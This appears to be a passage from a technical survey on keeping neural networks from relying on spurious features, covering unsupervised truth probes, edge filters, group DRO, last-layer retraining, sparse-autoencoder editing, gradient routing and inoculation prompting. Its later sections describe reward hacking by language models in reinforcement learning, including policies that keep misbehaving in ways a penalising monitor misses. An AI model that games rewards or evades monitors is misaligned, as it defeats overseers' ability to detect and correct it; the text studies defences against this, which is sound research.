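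### When another feature is more salient than truth

Unsupervised elicitation tries to do without the human choice. It looks for something in a language model's activations that behaves the way truth should, using no labels. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), a linear probe reads the model's activations for two versions of a prompt, one affirming a claim and the other denying it. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions, a standard form of the loss is

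(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that tracks truth satisfies both conditions. But suppose the prompt mentions that a professor favours one of two answers. "The professor would agree" is also true of exactly one version in each pair, so a probe that tracks the professor's opinion can reach the same loss. Which of the two probes training produces tends to depend on salience, meaning how prominent each feature is in the activations.

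Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. Each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a professor's answer that matched one of the two at random. They tested CCS, methods that prompt the model with its own earlier answers, and "easy-to-hard" probes, which are trained on labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that they will generalise to harder problems.

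The professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had extra punctuation instead, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 5 points, and when it was in a different tense, accuracy changed by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features to the model, though they infer this from the results and did not measure salience separately.

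The methods' predictions also tended not to follow the question in the prompt. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods' predictions matched the speaker's political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the question was about correctness. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes. On online comments, when the question was about sexual explicitness, nearly all the methods' predictions matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

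Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds CCS's loss to the loss on an easy labelled task, so that the labels can rule out features unrelated to truth. The other combines up to 256 probes, in the hope that truth is among the salient features even if it is not the most salient. Some versions also weight each probe by its accuracy on the easy task, so these labels replace the human in the CoinRun experiment. The methods helped in some tests, but none was reliable.

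The tests favored the unsupervised probes in two ways. A probe trained without labels can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which, so the researchers chose whichever assignment scored better. They also used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified problems. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better. In real use, people relying on a probe would have no correct answers to check it against, so it could track the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

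## Imposing the restriction when training from scratch

A designer who can specify the forbidden features can restrict a network's use of them by changing the inputs, the architecture, the loss or the weight given to each training example. Changes to the inputs or architecture can impose a hard restriction, while changes to the loss or weighting usually impose a soft one. The standard experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

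### Edge filters and small receptive fields

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) compared hard restrictions on image classifiers. To suppress colour and texture, they passed every image through an edge detector before giving it to the network. The Canny detector smooths the image, converts it to greyscale and keeps only a black-and-white drawing of the outlines. The Sobel detector records how sharply the brightness changes at each point, so some texture survives.

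To suppress shape, they changed the architecture to a BagNet, a convolutional network in which only a small area of the image, called the receptive field, can affect each local detector. In this version, each detector covered a 20 × 20 pixel patch of a 96 × 96 pixel image, and the later layers pooled the results without using the patches' positions. Such a network can detect fur but not the outline of a whole cat.

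Jain and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 labelled photographs in ten categories. They then added a spurious feature by giving each category its own colour tint, and repeated the training. The test photographs had no tint.

| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training photographs | Test accuracy, tinted training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 53.7% | 14.0% |
| Canny edges | 56.3% | 56.0% |
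| Sobel edges | 55.5% | 55.1% |
| BagNet | 52.0% | 13.1% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The tint barely affected the networks trained on edges, but the BagNet did as badly as the unrestricted network, because a small patch shows the tint as clearly as the whole photograph does. Edge filters would not stop every shortcut either. In the stars-and-moons problem, for example, a network could still use location.

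### Training restricted networks together

Jain and colleagues also used unlabelled photographs without the tint to co-train pairs of networks. In co-training, each network labels the images, and both then train on the labels that either network was most confident about. They repeated this 20 times, using more of the images each time. A network trained on edges cannot use the tint, so its labels contradict the shortcut. Co-training with a Canny network raised the BagNet's accuracy to 55.3%, compared with 13.5% when the BagNet trained on its own labels. Training the two networks separately and then combining their predictions gave 48.3%, worse than the Canny network alone.

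Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, with hair colour as the shortcut. The labelled data contained only blond women and non-blond men, while the unlabelled data had equal numbers of all four combinations. An unrestricted network trained on the labelled data reached 67.1% accuracy, and a Canny network reached 80.9%. They then co-trained a Canny network with a BagNet and trained a new, unrestricted network on the resulting labels. The new network reached 92.0% accuracy and correctly classified 87% of non-blond women, compared with 47% for an unrestricted network trained on its own labels. The new network could use colour, so the edge restriction affected it only through the labels.

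This worked because the unlabelled data contained counterexamples. When hair colour matched gender perfectly in the unlabelled data too, the final network reached only 78.5%, less than the Canny network had achieved from the labelled data alone.

### What the filters cost

Edge filters did not reduce accuracy in the test with 1,000 ordinary photographs, but they did on some other datasets. With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller photographs, Jain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.5% for an unrestricted network, 51.9% with Sobel edges and 45.5% with Canny edges. On the full CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.7% for an unrestricted network and 86.2% with Sobel edges. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, a much larger collection, it was 60.3% for an unrestricted network, 51.9% with Sobel edges and 52.6% for the BagNet.

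Some categories are hard to recognize without the cue that the restriction removes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, point out that it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange without texture, or a lion from a tabby cat without shape. They trained a network to rely on shape and tested it on 200 ImageNet categories. Its top five guesses included the right category 73.9% of the time, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary network.

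Researchers disagree about how strongly ordinary networks rely on texture. A designer who wants a network to use both shape and texture can choose a softer method. Li and colleagues combined the shape of one photograph with the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's surface. They labelled this image 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon, and added images like it to the usual training data. The accuracy of the large network ResNet-152 rose from 78.6% to 79.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and from 11.3% to 22.4% on photographs with their local texture replaced. When the labels counted only the shape, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 78.6%. The mixed labels still train the network to use texture, so they would not suit a designer who knew that texture was spurious.

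### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses two networks in sequence to try to approximate a restriction that no filter can impose, such as keeping only the shape of a bird's beak and feet from a photograph. The first network predicts named concepts, such as "webbed feet", which the designer has to choose and label in the training images. The second predicts the label from the concept scores alone, so the concepts seem to be the only features that can affect the answer.

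However, forbidden information can leak through the scores. A score is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information about something other than the concept. Suppose "webbed feet" is the only concept, and a designer trains both networks together to lower the sum of the concept loss and the label loss. Training might produce these scores:

| | Land background | Water background |
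|---|---|---|
| No webbed feet | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Webbed feet | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and if the four cases are equally common, the average concept loss is only about 0.03. Yet the scores also identify the background exactly. If the second network has a hidden layer, it can map 0.05 and 0.99 to "waterbird" and 0.01 and 0.95 to "landbird", classifying by background and ignoring the feet. This lowers the label loss whenever the background predicts the label better than the concepts do. Leakage is therefore a particular risk when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, webbed feet alone are not enough to identify every waterbird, because grebes don't have them.

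Training the concept network first and then fixing its weights removes the direct pressure to encode the background. The scores can still leak some information about it. If water often hides a bird's feet, an uncertain score for the feet suggests a water background. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the information in the decimals but also discards legitimate uncertainty.

Rounding does not help if the concept network uses a shortcut. If most webbed feet in the training data appear near water, the concept network can predict "webbed feet" from the water. The second network then uses only a permitted concept, but the model as a whole still relies on the background. A designer can check for this by changing the background behind a bird and measuring whether the concept scores change.

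### Penalising input gradients

A designer can also leave the inputs and the architecture alone and add a penalty to the loss. In the method of Ross and colleagues, the designer supplies a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙd · ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙd ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here xₙd is the value of input d in example n, pₙₖ is the predicted probability of category k, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The part before λ₁ and the part after λ₂ are both standard: the first is the classification loss, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The λ₁ part is the restriction, and it measures how quickly the log probabilities would change if each masked pixel became slightly brighter.

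This penalty restored normal accuracy on the handwritten digits with grey patches. As with IRM, a designer cannot choose its strength, λ₁, by measuring accuracy on data where the shortcut still works. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one left the network no more accurate than guessing.

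They also tried the penalty without a mask from the designer. They trained a network, masked the inputs with the largest gradients, trained another network with that mask, and repeated the process. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some reliance on the patches had returned, so somebody still has to choose among the resulting networks.

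### Why a small gradient is not enough

A gradient describes only very small changes around one input. Suppose a patch is always either black (s = 0) or white (s = 1) in the training data, and the network's output is 3s² − 2s³. The slope, 6s(1 − s), is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero even though changing the patch from black to white moves the output from 0 to 1.

High confidence can also hide a network's dependence on a feature. With two categories, a network typically computes a score and converts it to a probability p, and the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score. At p = 0.999, the slope of p is about a thousandth of the score's. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be close to zero when an input is far from the boundary between categories. Their formula largely avoids this by using log probabilities, whose sum has a slope of (1 −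 2p) times that of the score. But this slope is zero at p = 0.5, when the network is undecided.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied how a function behaves between training examples when its slope along the forbidden feature must be zero at each example. They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and found that the fitted function could still change with that feature. Their lower bound on this change became small only if they made the function very smooth. Designers of deep networks usually cannot impose smoothness along the forbidden feature alone, so the core feature also becomes harder to use. In a small network with two inputs, the boundary between the categories ran in the right direction at each training example but curved in between, and a strong penalty on the weights straightened it.

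The alternative is to change the masked part of the input by a larger amount and train the network to give the correct label anyway. A designer can add random noise, search for the change that raises the loss most, or calculate an upper limit on the loss over a range of changes. Heo and colleagues recommend the last option only for small networks. In the example with the black and white patches, a large enough change would expose the dependence that the gradient missed.

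Random noise works less well when many forbidden inputs carry the same information. Heo and colleagues considered a linear model with D forbidden inputs, all equal to the correct output, and one core input equal to the correct output plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each forbidden input, the core input's weight is

K/(K + D)

With K = 10, the core input's weight is 91% of the total when there is one forbidden input but only 9% when there are 100, because the model can average the forbidden inputs and largely cancel the added noise. If training shifted all the forbidden inputs by the same random amount, the noise would not cancel, and the core input would keep a weight of K/(K + 1), or 91%, however many there were. This suggests changing the shade of a whole patch at once instead of adding noise to each pixel. Heo and colleagues instead combined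 perturbations with the gradient penalty. They report error rates 20–90% lower than those of the best earlier methods on their four datasets.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Masks are no use if the designer cannot mark the forbidden feature in the input. It may still be possible to sort the training examples by label and spurious feature, and then change how much each group counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The training set has 4,795 images:

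| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2%, so they have little effect on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst-served group:

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(x, y)

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It multiplies the gradient from each example by the weight of its group. With η = 0.1, a group with a loss of 2 gains about 21% in weight, relative to a group with a loss of 0.1, each time the algorithm updates both.

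Large networks can make this objective ineffective by memorising the training set, as they can with IRM. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so changing the groups' weights has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training data, either by penalising the network's weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set.

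| Training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

When the network cannot fit all the training data, minimising the average loss fits the smallest group poorly, whereas group DRO protects it. With the standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA both objectives gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Early stopping raised group DRO's result on CelebA to 88.3%.

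Memorisation is also a bigger problem for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler option is to sample every group equally often, which gives each group a fixed weight. After tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below group DRO (77.7%). Fixed weights cannot adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others.

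Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it needs some examples that contradict the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues stress that a spurious correlation can be perfect. In that case the groups that contradict the shortcut are empty, so Group DRO has no counterexamples to weight more heavily.

### Retraining the last layer

A network can fail on the counterexamples even though it has learned the core feature. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Suppose those layers produce b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer computes b + 2g and the network predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and gets the wrong label. The earlier layers identified the bird correctly,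 but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence of this on Waterbirds. They trained networks on versions of the dataset, then tested them on birds against matching, mismatched and plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
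|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without counterexamples recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network never trained on backgrounds. The score for a full photograph was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the example of b and g.

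These networks did not start from random weights. As is usual for Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues began with a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of its knowledge of birds may have come from there. They therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a harder picture at the bottom. The bottom picture was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet a new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy if it was another handwritten digit or an item of clothing. It couldn't do so reliably if the core feature was a photograph of a car or a truck, unless the training data included some counterexamples. (The theory of the XOR problem also suggests that counterexamples help a network learn both features.)

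The remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues took this dataset from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of each of the others. They trained the layer ten times, drawing a new random sample each time, and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because there were few examples relative to the number of features. Reusing the original training data worked less well.

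| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The table gives worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Ordinary training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% here, so improvements from different studies are not directly comparable.

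Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on the altered images gave a share of 81%.

Later comparisons have mostly supported the main claim. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and others found in 2022 that, across several problems, ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialised methods such as group DRO. In 2023, Qiu and others removed the need for a balanced dataset by retraining the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to those with a high loss.

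### When each method is worth its cost

If a small dataset with group labels is available, retraining the last layer is the natural first step. It takes minutes even with more than a million images, and it needs no group labels for the main training set. If worst-group accuracy is still low afterwards, the earlier layers probably lack a good version of the core feature, and it may be worth adding group labels to the whole training set and using group DRO. Each run of group DRO takes less than 5% more computing time than ordinary training, but the designer may need many runs to tune it.

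If the data contain no counterexamples to the spurious correlation, reweighting cannot help, and the designer has to restrict the feature directly. An edge filter is easy to apply and can suit small datasets whose shortcut is a colour or a texture, if the outlines still distinguish the categories. On a large dataset, losing five to eight points of accuracy is hard to justify unless the shortcut would do more harm.

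Masks are worthwhile when the forbidden feature has a definite location, especially if a program can find it, as with a hospital's tag that always looks the same on an X-ray. The designer should then train with large changes to the masked region rather than rely on a gradient penalty alone. Painting over the feature in both training and use takes even less work, but the shape of the painted area must not reveal what was there. Concept bottlenecks need the most labelling, so they make most sense when people also want to inspect and correct the concepts, as a doctor might before accepting a diagnosis.

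## Imposing the restriction when fine-tuning a pretrained model

A pretrained language model already has features for gender, sentiment and many other concepts, so the designer has to control which of them fine-tuning uses for the new task. The designer can remove the unwanted features from the model, or confine what fine-tuning learns about them to a few added weights and then delete those weights. The designer can also request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that fine-tuning has less effect on how the model responds to prompts without that request.

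### Finding and removing features with SHIFT

Neurons in a language model, unlike those in Singla and Feizi's image network, rarely have one clear meaning. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

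Here x is the activation at one place in the model, each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active unit i is. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not capture. Training penalises unit activity, so almost all units are zero on any one input. Crowd workers found these units significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

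1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the classifier's performance on its training data, and list the units with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each listed unit most strongly, and at the words whose probabilities change most without it. The person decides whether the unit is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant units, which means setting them to zero so that later layers cannot use them.
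4. If accuracy has suffered, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

Ablating each unit separately to measure its effect would take too long, so the first step estimates the effects from gradients. A single gradient can be misleading, as it can in a penalty on input gradients. In the earlier example, if s is a unit's activation and the output is 3s² − 2s³, the slope at s = 1 is zero even though ablating the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0. Marks and colleagues average the slope at ten points between zero and the actual activation. In this example the average is 0.99, close to the true effect of 1.

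The researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier's inputs were the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The first step produced a list of 67 units, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.

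The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "female". It should be close to 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
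| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 units chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%. Retraining narrowed the gap further, even though it used the same biased biographies, apparently because information about the profession was the easiest way left to fit the labels once the gender units were gone.

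In the most informative comparison, Marks and colleagues used balanced labels to find the 55 units that contributed most to gender accuracy, then ablated them. Average accuracy was the same as when people chose the units, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. So people who interpreted the units did at least as well as a procedure with access to counterexamples. Ablating neurons chosen with the same labels gave a much worse result, and the researchers could interpret almost none of those neurons.

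However, the researchers judged the units themselves, and they knew that gender was the shortcut. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well somebody without it would do. A designer could edit a reward model in the same way, though it is harder to judge what is relevant to a good reply than what is relevant to being a nurse.

### Replacing the human judge

Reading 67 units by hand is feasible, but reading thousands is not. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure, with a language model as the judge, and applied it to Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version that uses professional biographies and product reviews. Its score is

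S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is accuracy on the intended task. A score of 0 means that ablation did not help, and 1 means that it did as well as training on balanced labels. By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment scored 26.6/31.1, or 0.86, before retraining, and the best neurons scored 0.44.

The tests compare autoencoders, and a high score suggests that an autoencoder has separate units for concepts such as gender and profession. In the automated experiments, scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81. Despite this correlation, a designer who hasn't identified the shortcut may still need the judge, because one of the selection methods already uses information about the spurious feature to choose candidate units, and that designer doesn't have this information.

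### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted concept while fine-tuning is under way. The basic operation is a projection. If h is the activation at some layer and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, the network continues with

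h′ = h − (v · h)·v

which has no component along v. A designer could take v from an interpretable unit in a sparse autoencoder, or from the difference between the average activations on examples with and without the concept.

Suppose h has two components, p for profession and g for gender, and the output is w₁p + w₂g. Both components predict the label in training, so ordinary fine-tuning would increase both weights. If the network projects out g, the output is w₁p. The loss no longer depends on w₂, so the gradient for w₂ is zero and w₂ keeps its starting value. If that value was zero, the output still won't depend on gender after the designer removes the projection. If w₂ was already large after pretraining, removing the projection will restore the model's reliance on gender, because the projection only prevented fine-tuning from adding to it.

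The projection also removes the gradient's component along v during backpropagation, so fine-tuning does not push earlier layers to represent gender more strongly at the point where the projection is applied.

The projection can also weaken the core feature if its direction is not perpendicular to the one being removed. Suppose profession lies along (1, 0) and gender along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender direction turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the profession signal is a fifth weaker and fine-tuning has to compensate with larger weights. Removing many directions makes this loss more likely.

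### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets fine-tuning learn from the forbidden feature but controls where the learning takes place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a change to backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through a network to find the gradient for each weight. The designer gives each training example a mask m for selected parts of the network. In the simplest case, an activation a becomes

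m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask has no effect on the network's output. In the backward calculation, the mask multiplies the gradient by m. With m = 1 the weights behind this activation learn from the example as usual, and with m = 0 they learn nothing from it through this route.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to the network, send them the gradients from examples labelled as relevant, and delete the neurons after training. They call this "expand, route, ablate". The extra neurons also seem to take over related learning from unlabelled examples, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Without absorption, the method would have little advantage over discarding the labelled examples. Their explanation is that the extra neurons develop features that also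 help with similar examples. The network then makes smaller errors on those examples, so the rest of it learns less from them.

One demonstration used a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", the gradients at several layers were routed to a single dimension of the activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although gradients had not been routed for any of those words. Adding a number to this dimension made the model write about California.

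A smaller model was trained on children's stories, with the aim of making it bad at stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of the capability than training from scratch without the labelled stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data. An alternative design with a separate module for labelled stories worked only when every forest or tree story was labelled, because unlabelled stories never pass through the module and so it cannot learn from them.

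Cloud and colleagues also trained a very small policy to reach one of two kinds of square on a 5 × 5 grid. With labels for 5% of the squares, routing did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. They warn that the results depend heavily on what the designer routes and where, and that the remaining network may not behave coherently after ablation.

### Routing misbehaviour in reinforcement learning

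In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues adapted the method to large language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. A monitor flags some hacks but systematically misses others. Their version, GRAFT, leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. The two adapters add 0.7% to the size of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights.

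Both adapters are active when the policy produces answers for training. The updates depend on the monitor:

- If the monitor does not flag an answer, both adapters learn from it.
- If the monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, with twice the usual gradient.

After training, the designer deletes the forget adapter. The remaining weights would then be producing answers without it for the first time, so Ward and colleagues also train the model with only the retain adapter active, in a separate "anchor" environment that doesn't allow hacks.

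The monitor never changes the reward, which matters because policies can learn to satisfy a monitor that does. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged answers, the policy still misbehaved in ways the monitor did not flag.

The training algorithm normally compares each answer with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, then reinforces those above the average. Ward and colleagues average only the answers that the monitor didn't flag, because the retain adapter learns only from those. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags the first two. The average of all four is 0.75, which puts one unflagged answer 0.25 above it and the other 0.75 below, so on balance the adapter would learn to make its own answers less likely. The average of the two unflagged answers is 0.5, which puts one 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below.

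One test of GRAFT used arithmetic puzzles in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could also earn full reward through several hacks that did not solve the puzzle, and the monitor detected only one of them. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on examples that included some hacks, and it hacked 4.7% of the time.

| Model | Share of answers that were hacks |
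|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| GRAFT before deleting the forget adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deleting it | 1.6% |
| GRAFT after deletion, without the anchor environment | 0.4% |
| Same adapters, without routing | about 22% |

The control runs in the last row had the same two adapters, and the researchers also deleted one at the end, but both adapters had learned from every answer. Deleting half of the new weights therefore doesn't remove the hacks unless routing has put the hacks in that half. Accuracy on a version of the puzzles with no opportunity to hack was about the same with and without routing. Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT's gain over the starting model as roughly 16 percentage points, but a table in their paper gives 60.2% for the starting model and 79.2% for GRAFT, a difference of 19 points.

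### Why missed examples do less harm

The retain adapter still learns from hacks the monitor misses, so it isn't obvious why it learned so few. A simplified example partly explains why. Suppose the output is (r + f)·s, where s is a forbidden feature that always equals 1, r is a weight the designer will keep, and f is a weight the designer will delete. Both weights start at zero, and each example increases them in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − r − f. In ordinary training, they grow together and stop at 0.5 each.

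Suppose a monitor flags half the examples and the updates follow GRAFT's rule. On average f grows three times as fast as r, so training ends with f = 0.75 and r = 0.25, and deleting f removes three quarters of the dependence. If the designer had instead discarded the flagged examples and trained r alone on the rest, r would have reached 1, because the unflagged examples contain the same feature and there would have been no f to reduce the error.

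The experimental result was better than we would expect from this example. Ward and colleagues suggest that in the arithmetic puzzles, the policy learned the detectable hack so well that it had little to gain from trying others. As a result, undetected hacks hardly appeared in training. This cannot explain their results with fixed datasets, or with some smaller policies that produced undetected hacks throughout training. For those cases they propose two other mechanisms, absorption and one like the example above, but they consider their evidence for both limited.

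The method can fail when the flagged examples are too different from the missed ones. Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million weights in six simple environments, where GRAFT reduced hacking more than any alternative they tried. But when they swapped which hacks the monitor could detect in one environment, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In another environment, the policy eventually produced only hacks, so training had no honest answers to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

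The forget adapter may have learned something more general than the arithmetic hacks. On programming problems in a similar format, the model from the arithmetic experiment hacked 39.6% of the time with the forget adapter and 9.9% without it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. But in four of five other prompt formats, the forget adapter hardly changed the rate of hacking.

A larger experiment trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. About half the recordings contained hacks, and a fifth of those had labels. When the prompt told the models to hack, the GRAFT model never did so in 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each hacked about 30% of the time. Without such a prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only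 one training run. Also, designers don't always want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

All the monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings where penalties fail. The experiments therefore show that routing can help in such settings, but not how common those settings are.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the network. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. Because the model already follows instructions to some extent, the added instruction makes it fit the flawed training data better from the start, so fine-tuning has less to change.

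One of their experiments concerned a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model from 2024, scored the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. Each review had tags for the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. The researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and the others 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews mentioning ambiance had the lower scores.

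One inoculation prompt was just the statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the biased data. Even the worst of the six prompts did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a warning in the test prompt. These results are averages over at least ten runs. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation also helped in a second version of the experiment, with food as the shortcut and no tags.

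Wichers and colleagues model the effect with a simple equation. Let T be how strongly a model shows some trait, such as giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. Then

T_after = T_before + k · (T_data − T_prompted)

T_before and T_after are the levels without the instruction, before and after fine-tuning. T_data is the level in the training data, and T_prompted is the level with the instruction, before fine-tuning. The factor k is how much of the change carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it.

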